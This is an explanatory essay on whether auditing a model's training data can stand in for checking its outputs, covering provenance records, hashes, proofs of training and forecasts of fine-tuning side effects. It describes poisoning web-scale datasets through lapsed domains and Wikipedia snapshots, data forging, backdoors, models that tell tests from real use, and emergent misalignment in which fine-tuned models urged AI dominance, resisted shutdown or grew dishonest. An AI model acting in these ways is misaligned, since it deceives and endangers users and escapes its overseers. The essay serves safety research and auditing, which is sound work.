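# Can Auditing a Model's Training Data Replace Checking Its Outputs?

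## What do input auditing and output verification each establish?

In machine learning, a programmer collects examples instead of writing rules, then runs a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a program until it does well on those examples. The resulting program is called a model. Spam filters are an early, simple example. People sort a few thousand emails into spam and everything else, and the training procedure uses them to produce a model that sorts new emails.

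People can learn little about what a large model will do from its weights, so those who rely on one look for other evidence. Input auditing means examining what goes into training, chiefly the data and its origin, to judge whether the resulting model deserves trust. Output verification means checking what the trained model produces. Replacing output verification with input auditing assumes that a model trained on good data will behave well.

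A real spam filter illustrates the difference. Hopkins, Reeber and colleagues (1999) at Hewlett-Packard Labs compiled 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, and described them in *SPAM E-mail Database*. Each email is represented by 57 numbers, most of which record how often a particular word or character occurs. The UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive of datasets, distributes the collection.

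### Two claims about two different things

Training is a function. It takes a dataset D, an objective L (the score that training tries to improve), a procedure A (the kind of model, the algorithm and its settings) and some random choices r, such as the starting values of the parameters, and it returns a model f:

f = T(D, L, A, r)

Auditing the training data D establishes a claim P(D), such as "every email in D carries the label its recipient gave it". Verifying the outputs of the model f trained on D establishes a claim Q(f), such as "less than a fifth of the spam gets past f". The question is when P(D) implies Q(f).

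The model f depends partly on L, A and r, but P(D) describes only the data. P(D) therefore guarantees Q only if Q holds for every objective, procedure and random start the developer might have used. Without limits on these, the guarantee fails, because a procedure that stops before its first adjustment returns a random model, however good the emails were. The Hewlett-Packard filter is a more realistic example. With ordinary training, it misfiled about 7% of emails. Even if all those errors were missed spam, less than a fifth of the spam would have got through. But losing a wanted email is much worse than seeing an unwanted one, and when the researchers required that no wanted email be marked as spam, 20 to 25% of the spam got through. Q therefore holds for the first filter but not the second, although both used the same emails with the same labels.

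Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a study of what access auditors need, that one training dataset can produce many models, which may differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. Researchers call this model multiplicity or underspecification. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues write in *Auditing AI* that the same records can produce, for example, hiring software that discriminates and hiring software that does not, and that at best an auditor can work out from the data which models are likely.

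Good outputs also don't show that the training data was properly obtained. An email filter that never misfiles anything may have been trained on mail copied without permission, and no number of test emails would reveal this. Cen and Alur note that querying a model cannot establish what its developers intended or whether they followed good practice. For questions about the data itself, such as consent or privacy, the relevant evidence comes from input auditing, not test scores.

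### Four senses of "clean"

Clean data is data that passed an audit, so the term is uninformative until one knows what the audit looked for. People use it to make at least four different claims.

One thing an input audit can establish is where each item came from. The origins of the 1999 emails are well established. The spam came from the laboratory's postmaster and from people who had filed the spam they received, and the rest came from filed work and personal mail.

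Another standard is the absence of forbidden content, such as abuse or private information. The collection must fail this standard because its spam includes chain letters and pornography, and removing them would deprive the filter of examples of what it is supposed to catch.

"Clean" can also mean that the labels are correct. Here the labels came largely from people sorting their own mail, who are about the best available judges of which messages they did not want.

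The last sense is that the data represent how people will use the model, and here the collection fails. The wanted mail came from one workplace, so the word "george" and the telephone area code 650 both indicate that an email is not spam. Hopkins and colleagues warn that such clues help a personal filter, but that anyone building a general one would have to hide them or gather wanted mail from a much wider range of people. A model that relies on "george" has learned a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in the training data but is not the rule the model was meant to learn.

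An auditor can in principle settle three of the four by looking at the data, its labels and its history. Representativeness also depends on what the data will be used for. The same 4,601 emails are a fair sample for a filter on George's email but a poor one for a filter in a hospital.

### Three kinds of output check

The most direct check examines one output at a time. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes an ideal version. Its verifier V is a simple, efficient program that a person wrote and proved sound. V receives a question x and an answer y, queries the model further, and then accepts or rejects the answer. Soundness means that for every x and every wrong y, V accepts with probability at most some small number s, whatever model it queries. A user who runs V on an answer therefore has a guarantee about that answer without needing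 to know anything about the training data or the model.

However, such a verifier needs a precise definition of a right answer, which exists for arithmetic but not for spam. Only the person who received an email can judge whether it was unwanted.

Testing on held-out cases, meaning examples kept back from training, asks for less. In the notation of Amit and colleagues, let μ be the distribution from which inputs come and F\*(x) the correct answer to x. A model is α-correct if

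Pr[f(x) = F\*(x)] ≥ α, for x drawn from μ.

The 7% error rate is a claim of this kind, with α at about 0.93. It is an average, so it doesn't guarantee that the filter will classify any particular email correctly. It also applies to only one μ. If the held-out emails come from the same Hewlett-Packard mailboxes as the training emails, the filter scores better on the test by relying on "george", so the test can share the flaw in the training data that it was supposed to expose. A test on ordinary mail will also tend to miss a backdoor, which is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular feature.

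Some claims are only about averages, such as the claim that a filter blocks more mail from one group of senders than from another. Somebody could inspect every blocked email, find each decision defensible, and still miss this gap. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) study the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. A single query cannot reveal it, and their simulated auditors used between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate.

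Formal proof, the third kind, applies to the model as a whole. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) trained models, including some that detect spam accounts on Twitter. One property they consider is monotonicity. If two accounts differ only in their number of followers, the model must not rate the account with more followers as more suspicious, because followers are expensive to fake. A program searches for a pair of accounts that breaks this rule, training corrects the model on that pair, and the process repeats until the program can prove that no such pair exists. The proof covers every possible input, so unlike a test score, it still holds when the kinds of accounts change. Enforcing five properties at once lowered the rate at which the model caught spam accounts by 5.4%. The proof doesn't establish whether the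 model is right about any given account, because it guarantees only the property that somebody wrote down, and nobody knows how to write down "this account is spam" as a property.

*Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) shows how far the results of a test and a proof can differ. It studies small trained components inside language models that answer questions by following chains of statements about families. The components work in repeated passes, and the language model reads their answers at certain passes. One component answered all 3,000 random test cases correctly when left to run until it settled, but at the passes where the model reads its answer, it made errors on chains of four or more statements. The attempt to prove it correct failed because it needed too many passes, a fault that a test run to the end could not have caught. The proofs succeeded for 23 other components at every problem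 size, but they take the components' inputs as given, so how well the language model reads those inputs still has to be measured.

### When D is several datasets

For the 1999 filter, D is one file. A company that built its filter on a language model today would have several, one for each stage of training.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. This produces a base model, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes as treating an instruction as text to complete. If asked whether an email is spam, it may well continue with another question. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, in this case emails paired with the verdicts the company wants.

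Preference training suits qualities that have no single right answer, such as the tone of the filter's explanations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual sequence. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from these comparisons to predict which answer people will like, and further training teaches the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization is a shorter method that skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

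That final push is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training strengthens the ones that score well. The score can also come from a program. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers used only tasks with an unambiguous automatic check, to avoid the noise of a trained reward model. For the filter, the check might be whether its verdict matches the recipient's label.

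Reinforcement learning makes it difficult to audit training data in advance. It "reshapes the attempts a model already makes", according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of this stage of training. The model learns from the text of these attempts, which does not exist until training is under way. Before then, an auditor can read only the tasks and the grading rule.

Distillation means training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. For example, a large model might label a million emails to train a small filter. The filter's training data then comes from another model, which has training data of its own.

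*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full view of the whole training sequence, because the Allen Institute for AI published the data for every stage of its Olmo 3 models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A middle stage meant to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge used another 100 billion, and training to handle long documents used 50 or 100 billion more. Separate datasets for fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning followed, and the fine-tuning data include synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning. A finding about the pretraining data does not establish anything about the data used later. The later stages also matter more than their size suggests, since Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that improvements in capability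 increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training.

### The slogan and its inverse

Programmers have long said "garbage in, garbage out". In the notation above, the saying is that if P(D) is false, Q(f) is false:

not P(D) ⟹ not Q(f)

"Garbage in, garbage out" means that bad training data produces bad outputs, so clean data is necessary for good outputs. People take it to mean that clean data is also sufficient, which doesn't follow. Wrong labels will spoil a spam filter, but a filter trained on correct labels can still block a job offer because the email doesn't mention "George", a name the filter learned to associate with legitimate mail.

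The word "clean" can also mislead, because it can mean either that the data's origin is known or that the data is representative. An audit may establish that the data is clean in the first sense, and its reader may then expect the model to behave well. But if either kind of cleanness leads to good behaviour, it would be the second.

Bad training data does not always produce a worse model. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained one-billion-parameter language models on ordinary filtered web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They then scored the toxicity of the models' outputs from 0 to 100. The base model trained with 10% 4chan text was more toxic than the one trained without it, scoring 49.50 against 41.40. After preference training the order reversed, and the model with the toxic data scored 27.45 against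 38.86. Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on plenty of toxic text forms a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which later training can suppress more cleanly. When they used ordinary fine-tuning instead of preference training, the advantage shrank to less than two points. The study covers only small models and one kind of bad data, so it is a poor reason to seek out toxic data, but it shows that an audit for forbidden content in pretraining data can wrongly predict which finished model will be more toxic.

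### Why people make the inference anyway

Auditing training data is attractive partly because a developer can do it before paying for training. A fixed dataset also needs only one audit, whereas checking each output continues for as long as the model is in use.

Some outputs also go unchecked. When a spam filter deletes a wanted email, an error that Hopkins and colleagues call very undesirable, the recipient never sees the email, so nobody is in a position to report the mistake. Tests before release may also miss dangerous capabilities in the most capable models because, according to Bengio and colleagues, it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use. Auditing a dataset avoids this problem because the data does not change when someone inspects it.

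Outsiders may not be allowed to run the model at all. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven agreed questions. This was the only external investigation, and Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers could not query the main model involved. Such limits are not a strong reason to audit data instead, because companies guard their data too. Cen and Alur recommend that auditors at minimum be able to query the trained model, partly because this exposes no proprietary data or algorithms.

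The best case for inferring a model's outputs from its training data comes from *The Steering Budget* (2026), a study of how far developers can steer what generative models produce. A generative model learns to reproduce its data, so any property it reproduces well will appear in its outputs in about the same proportion as in the data, and a quick count over the data can replace a count over the outputs. For example, if a model is trained to write emails like those in the 1999 collection, of which 39.4% are spam, about 39% of what it writes should be spam. This depends on the model reproducing the property well, but training aims at predicting the data as a whole rather than at the particular property the auditor cares about. When in doubt, *The Steering Budget* advises sampling the model and comparing its outputs with the data to see whether the averages have shifted or variety has been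 lost.

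## What does a provenance record prove about the data a model was trained on?

Provenance is the record of where data came from and what people did to it before training. Some researchers separate the two. The survey *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) uses "provenance" for the origin of data and "lineage" for its later changes. An auditor needs both, because bad data can get in at any point from when a text is written to when a model is trained on it.

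For the 1999 spam collection, researchers at Hewlett-Packard gathered emails, reduced them to numbers and left out the text, so nobody who downloads the file can check the numbers against the messages. A licence sets out what others may do with the collection, and the file sits on a server until a training program loads a copy. To claim that a filter learned from those emails, an auditor has to trust the source, the collection, the transformation, the licence, the storage and the loading. That is fairly easy with one file and a few known contributors, but the data for a language model may have billions of sources, some of them other models, and several people may have repackaged it.

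### What the paperwork covers

A provenance record is usually a document written by the dataset's creators. The best-known template, the datasheet, covers why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, and how people should use it. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that fewer developers were writing datasheets as datasets grew, partly because attribution takes so much work and partly because copyright lawsuits had made disclosure risky. When one collection absorbs another, the record of the original sources is often lost. The project's volunteers read about 500 academic papers to recover this information.

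Such documents also describe a dataset as a whole. *Embedding Provenance in Computer Vision Datasets with JSON-LD* (2026) points out that they do not give the origin of each item or the changes made to it. This matters in medicine, where a model that finds tumours depends on who outlined the tumour in each scan. *VIDS* (2026), a proposed standard for medical images, scored four existing datasets on provenance, and they averaged 0.4 out of 5. Three had no record of how individual annotations were made.

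The documents also don't connect datasets to models. Stanford researchers found images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a list of about five billion captioned web images, and recommended withdrawing the models trained on it where feasible. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), nobody could automate the withdrawal because no software linked the dataset to the models that came from it.

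### How accurate the records are

An auditor can measure this using licences, because a dataset's creator has often stated the terms somewhere and the label can be compared with them. Mahari and colleagues did so for 1,858 datasets used in fine-tuning. GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, three sites where developers look up datasets, listed no licence for 69 to 72% of them. A manual search reduced the share with no licence to about 30%. The sites also listed licences that were too permissive, in 29% of cases on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code, apparently because contributors had often copied the licence of the accompanying code.

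Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache-2.0 allow almost any use, provided that the licence text and a copyright notice accompany the work. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 96.5% of datasets labelled with such a licence lacked the text, and only 2.3% had both the text and a notice. Among the GitHub applications built on these datasets, 74.2% had both, so the practice is common among programmers but has not spread to datasets.

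In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) followed licences along 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Share-alike terms, which require derived works to carry the same terms, reached the application in 4.7% of the chains that began with them, compared with 95.1% for permissive terms. One small text model, used by 1,656 applications, is labelled Apache-2.0 although nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence and three are share-alike. These figures cover only models whose makers declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face, and nobody knows whether the rest are better or worse.

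A wrong provenance record can be costly. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under an MIT label. In a case against Anthropic, a court held that training on the books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not, and Jewitt and colleagues report that the company settled for $1.5 billion. Had Anthropic bought the same texts and trained on them in the same way, it would have produced the same model, so the source of the books determined the company's liability but did not affect the model's outputs.

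### Hashes and signatures

A document can be wrong, or describe an earlier version of the data. Cryptography can link a record to a file more firmly. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash. Changing one letter of the file produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. An auditor who kept the hash of a dataset can therefore tell whether a later copy is identical. If someone adds a digital signature by signing the hash with a secret key, anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that the file has not changed since.

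In May 2025, six security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security* (NSA, 2025), guidance built largely on these tools. They recommend that curators sign the original data and that each person who later changes it sign the revision. A cropped image, for example, should go into the database as a new entry with the change recorded. The database should be a signed ledger that people can add to but whose past entries they cannot alter without detection. Each time a training run opens the database, the operator should verify the database's certificate and stop the run if the check fails.

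If followed exactly, this would protect the data from signing until the training program opens it. It would do much less to address problems at the source. The agencies also recommend content credentials, which are signed notes attached to a photograph or other file about its origin and edits, but acknowledge that these cannot establish whether the content is true. They offer less for data crawled from the open web, which has no trusted original to hash. They suggest trusting a caption only if it appears with the same image on many websites, and advise organisations that cannot vet crawled data not to use it for now.

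### Data that changes after the check

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage their makers from distributing the images themselves. Each developer downloads the images separately. An auditor may have vetted every image on the list, but the images at those addresses can change before a developer downloads them two years later. Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use.

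In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated the cost of exploiting the gap. When a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and serve a different picture at the old address. For $60, a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. All ten datasets in the study were vulnerable to this attack. One, COYO-700M, had taken nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release a buyer could already have taken control of 0.1% of it for $1,000.

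To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought some of the lapsed domains, served no pictures, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already poisoned them and found none.

A maintainer can keep altered pictures out of the downloaded dataset by publishing the SHA-256 hash of each original picture beside its address. The downloader then discards any picture whose hash does not match. Six of the datasets began publishing hashes after Carlini and colleagues reported the problem.

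But a hash also rejects harmless changes, such as when a website shrinks its images. The researchers had kept the original 2018 images from one dataset, Conceptual Captions. Of its 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so checking hashes would have discarded more than 60% of the available images. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match one. Hashes also only help if someone checks them. Two older face datasets had included hashes for years, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify them.

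Bad data can also have a valid hash. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its articles on a predictable schedule, so a vandal can edit an article shortly before the snapshot reaches it. Moderators soon repair the live page, but the snapshot keeps the vandalised text, and its hash will match on every later download. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles this way, ignoring obstacles such as blocked accounts. Holding each snapshot back for a day and applying moderators' corrections would remove most of these edits.

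### Showing which data the model learned from

A developer could train a model on one dataset and show the auditor a more acceptable one whose signature is valid and whose hashes all match.

It would help if an auditor could work out the dataset from the finished model's weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that this is not possible in general. Training usually proceeds in steps. At each step the procedure takes a small batch of examples, calculates for each one how the weights should move to reduce the error, and moves them by the average. Since only the average counts, a different batch with the same average leaves the same weights. Write w for the weights at one step, w′ for the weights at the next, and g(w, B) for the result of a step on batch B. A batch B\* from another dataset can stand in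 for B if

‖w′ − g(w, B\*)‖ ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance, needed because two computers rarely round in exactly the same way. If every batch in a training history has such a stand-in from the other dataset, that dataset can "forge" the original. Thudi and colleagues proved that stand-ins become almost certain to exist as batches grow, provided both datasets are samples from the same population, and they found approximate ones by drawing many batches at random and keeping the closest.

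So a developer asked to delete someone's data could leave the model unchanged and produce a training history in which that person never appears. Thudi and colleagues conclude that claims about training data must rest on outside scrutiny of the training process.

In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) repeated honest training steps to measure the ordinary rounding noise, then compared it with the errors that existing forgeries leave. Replacing every example in a batch left an error at least 10,000 times the noise at standard precision, which an informed verifier would notice, but replacing a single example in a large batch sometimes brought the error close to the noise. It is also hard to decide how much error to tolerate, because a verifier who set the limit from the noise on one graphics card could reject an honest run from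 another, where the discrepancy was up to 100 times as large. The result of Thudi and colleagues therefore still holds when a verifier has only the model's weights, but a full training history is much harder to fake, except perhaps for one person's record or one copyrighted page.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to make such histories even harder to forge. In its proof-of-training-data protocol, a developer convinces a verifier that particular data produced particular weights. The developer hashes every example, combines the hashes with a random number, and hashes the result. The final hash fixes the starting weights and the order in which the model sees the data. Altering one example would scramble the whole order, so a developer cannot take an existing history and fit a more presentable dataset to it.

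The developer then gives the verifier the data, the settings and the copies of the weights saved during training. A model does unusually well on examples it has just seen, so the verifier checks whether each saved copy does better on the examples it was supposedly just trained on than on examples kept out of training. The verifier also looks for parts of the training where the weights changed suspiciously much, and repeats those parts to see whether the result matches. Apart from the repeated training, these checks add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training.

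In a trial on GPT-2, a small language model, Choi and colleagues added undeclared computer code to one stretch of training, amounting to 5% of its data. The memory check missed the code because a verifier cannot test for undeclared examples, but a jump in the weights revealed it and retraining confirmed it. A modest addition confined to a few stretches would go undetected. Choi and colleagues say their method therefore cannot detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data does not exist in advance, and it requires the verifier to see the developer's data and weights.

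### The price of a real proof

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for that access, because they let a developer prove a statement about secret data to a verifier without revealing the data. The developer first publishes a commitment to the dataset and the weights, which fixes both while keeping them hidden, and then proves that the declared training procedure produces those weights from that dataset. In ZkAudit, a system described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), auditors can later request further calculations and receive the results with proofs that they are correct.

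The obstacle is the amount of computation needed, since the proof has to cover every step of training. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, say this makes such proofs impractical for models like those behind today's chatbots. They cite Kaizen, one of the better systems, which needs about 15 minutes per step for a modest image classifier. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 run above would take about six months, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards.

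Proofs are more practical for fine-tuning. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes proofs for a method that trains only a small set of added weights. Each step takes 17 to 31 seconds to prove, so proving 10,000 steps in sequence would take about two to four days, though a laptop can check the final proof in a fifth of a second. The proof covers the fine-tuning data but not the pretraining data.

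Liang and colleagues reduced the computation their method needs by leaving the training data out of the proof. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then picks test texts, and the developer proves what score the model gets on them. Proving the main calculations takes about two minutes for a model with 13 billion weights. This method checks the model's outputs while keeping the model secret, and it is the kind of proof that comes closest to being practical for large models.

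### A perfect record

Suppose every record were complete and every model came with a proof of training. The auditor would know for certain which dataset was used and, if the proof covered the whole procedure, would also know the objective, the algorithm and the random choices. For the 1999 filter, the auditor could say who supplied each email, that nobody had altered it since, and that the filter had learned from these emails and no others. These facts would establish the data's origin and integrity, but they wouldn't correct a label that was wrong when somebody signed it, or stop the filter from counting the word "george" in an email's favour. To find out how the filter treats a stranger's email, the auditor would still have to run it or predict its behaviour from the data.

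## How well can a reader of the data predict how the model will behave?

An auditor who approves a dataset after reading it is predicting how a model trained on it will behave. For the 1999 emails, the auditor only has to predict how a spam filter will sort mail. A language model fine-tuned on one task still answers questions about other subjects, and the fine-tuning can change those answers too.

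### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known example in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for Python code and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security hole. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also told people that AI should enslave humans and suggested a large dose of sleeping pills to a user who was bored. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, it gave answers like these to neutral questions about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Betley and colleagues called this broad bad behaviour after fine-tuning on data with a narrow flaw "emergent misalignment". AI safety researchers who rated a list of possible results before publication found the real ones highly surprising.

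The 20% rate comes from eight questions that the team picked because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on the 48 questions the team had registered in advance. The rate has reached about 50% in some newer models, according to *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2026).

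The experiment also used two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code, and the model trained on it stayed well behaved. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The model trained on that dataset also passed the tests, so the dataset apparently did not cause misalignment. Yet an auditor scanning its answers for security holes would have found the same holes as in the dataset that did.

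Betley and colleagues suggested that a model can learn to write insecure code without learning malice if the training data gives a good purpose for the code. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later found that a stated purpose does not fully prevent misalignment. When they worded the test questions like the classroom requests in the training data, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. GPT-4o did so 0.3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code almost never did.

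An auditor who removes only the errors a layperson would notice can leave enough in the data to misalign a model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set. Both kinds of wrong answers misaligned the model, while correct answers did not. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. The scoring may partly explain this difference, because models trained on obvious errors more often gave absurd answers, which the grader excluded as incoherent.

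### People and models as readers

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, measured how well readers can predict a dataset's side effects. They used automated search to produce 6,575 small datasets that look like ordinary fine-tuning data but change a model's behaviour in other areas, for example by making it resist shutdown. On a test set of 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers predicted the side effect in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier language model scored 86%.

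The search favoured datasets that automated readers misjudge, so people may do better on ordinary data. But ordinary data can mislead too. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly on a dataset of business skills, and it turned out after the model's release that this dataset had made it more dishonest.

The effect of training data also depends on the model that learns from it. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on the same 13 harmful datasets with the same settings. They scored the change in each model's behaviour on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible behaviour). The average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Qwen's score may be so low because the fine-tuning method reached only part of its unusual architecture, and part of Ministral's may reflect lost ability. Without those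 two models, the averages still range from 0.079 to 0.306, so a reader can't judge how harmful a dataset is without knowing which model will be trained on it.

### Alignment forecasting

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces AlignmentForecastBench, a benchmark for this kind of prediction. Each of its more than 5,000 questions names a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a failure mode, such as deception or sycophancy (flattering users instead of correcting them). The forecaster must give the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will make the failure noticeably more common.

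There are 17 models, 16 failure modes and 32 datasets. Ten datasets each show one failure in one field, such as sycophantic business advice, and contain only answers that an automated safety monitor would let through. Six more contain verified factual answers. The other 16 come from two real fine-tuning collections, some with failures mixed in at rates of 10, 25 or 50%.

To get the right answers, the researchers fine-tuned the models and tested them. Each failure mode has 200 multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option, and each model answered every question 20 times. In one, a financial adviser asks for approval to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and the misaligned option congratulates them. A failure counts as having emerged if the model passes two thresholds:

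- The misaligned option became more popular across the 200 questions, by a statistical test at the 5% level.
- The average increase exceeded μ + Kσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes that the six factual datasets caused in the same model. The researchers set K for each model so that harmless data would rarely cross the line.

The second threshold is there because almost any fine-tuning shifts a model a little, and with 200 questions a rise of half a percentage point can be statistically significant.

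For the final test, the researchers held out the five most capable models and nine of the datasets. The forecaster learned only from weaker models and other data, then had to predict how the stronger models would respond to the new data. A developer with a new model is in the same position. The test had 426 questions, and the failure emerged in 95 of them.

The main score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Take one case at random in which the failure emerged and another in which it didn't. AUROC is the probability that the forecaster rated the first as riskier:

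AUROC = Pr[p(emerged case) > p(other case)]

with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

When the researchers simply showed frontier models 100 training examples and asked for a probability, the models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Ye and colleagues report 86%, but on a different task, in which readers had to identify the behaviour that a dataset induced. Here the forecaster must judge whether a named failure will cross a threshold in a particular model, which it usually doesn't. The target models did no better when asked to predict their own behaviour, scoring 0.448.

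### The four signals

Chen and colleagues did better by splitting the forecast into parts. Their forecaster uses four signals, all available before anyone trains the target model on the new data:

- R, the base rate, is how often this failure emerged in the earlier training runs.
- C, coherence, comes from reading the data. One language model searches the dataset, samples 100 to 200 of its 1,000 examples and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns. Another reads the report and scores how consistently the data would teach this particular failure.
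- B, breadth, is the highest C score the dataset gets for any of the 16 failures. It reflects the lesson of emergent misalignment, that data teaching one kind of bad behaviour often brings others with it.
- M is how often the target model already chooses the misaligned option.

A logistic regression, a standard formula for turning several measurements into a probability p, combines them. With each signal rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the fitted version is

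log(p / (1 − p)) = −1.97 + 0.96R + 2.40B − 0.50C − 0.19M

When all four signals are average, p is about 12%. If B and C are both one standard deviation higher, p rises to about 48%. B and C are nearly copies of each other, so the formula corrects one with the other, and dropping C changes almost nothing. The minus sign on C therefore doesn't mean that coherent corruption is safe.

This forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.801. On a version of the test where half the failures emerged, it classified 69.7% correctly. Without B and C, the forecaster never looks at the dataset, and its AUROC fell to 0.736. Reading the dataset therefore adds about 0.07 overall. It adds about 0.10 when the task is to predict which of several datasets will cause a given failure, which is closer to what an auditor wants to know.

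The forecaster is weaker at predicting differences between models, because only M depends on the target model and M contributes little. Chen and colleagues accept that the forecaster mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is. That estimate leaves out much of the variation that Domingues and colleagues measured.

### Removing the examples that look dangerous

A forecast made before training could also help a developer clean the data, whereas data attribution can only be used after training, because it traces a trained model's behaviour back to examples. Chen and colleagues tried this on 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a real fine-tuning dataset, all of which had passed content moderation. Their system forecast the likely failures, removed examples that showed them, and repeated the process until no forecast exceeded its harmless baseline, removing 244 conversations in total.

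In all four models, filtering reduced the misalignment that fine-tuning added, as measured by the multiple-choice tests. For Qwen3.5-4B, the average increase in misaligned answers fell from 2.05 to 0.92 percentage points. For the other three models, the improvement was under 0.3 points, too small to matter much. Removing 244 conversations at random worked less well than filtering for two of the models but better for GPT-4.1, and the researchers have not tested any explanation for this.

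The researchers also ran open-ended audits with Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one model holds a long conversation with the model under test and another rates how concerning the tested model's behaviour was, from 1 to 10. Across 1,500 conversations per version, GPT-4.1 scored 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on all the data and 2.91 after training on the filtered data. The difference between the last two scores is not statistically significant. Filtering may have had little effect because UltraChat contained little to remove. When the researchers replaced a tenth of it with sycophantic advice, filtering cut the added misalignment by 26% in one model and 59% in another. But those figures come from the multiple-choice tests, and the Petri result is a reason to doubt that such gains carry over to real conversations.

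### Running the data through the untrained model

The forecaster reads the data as text, but the text of some datasets gives no sign of how training on them will change the model. Models can pick up a preference from examples that never mention it, an effect called subliminal learning. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a task called Data2Behavior, which is to predict such effects before training, and a method that uses the model's internal activity to do it.

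As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. The method runs every training example through the untrained model, records the activations at the last token, and averages them to get a summary h for each layer. It then asks the untrained model test questions while adding a multiple of h to its activations a:

a′ = a + k·h

where k sets the strength. If the model now names pandas as its favourite animal more often, the method predicts that training on the data would have the same effect. On one model this took about 450 seconds of computing, against 1,700 to 2,500 for fine-tuning.

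The researchers tested it on data with no visible link to the preference that the data taught. Keyword searches and a reading by GPT-4o found no link. The table shows the share of Qwen3-14B's answers that named each target.

| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
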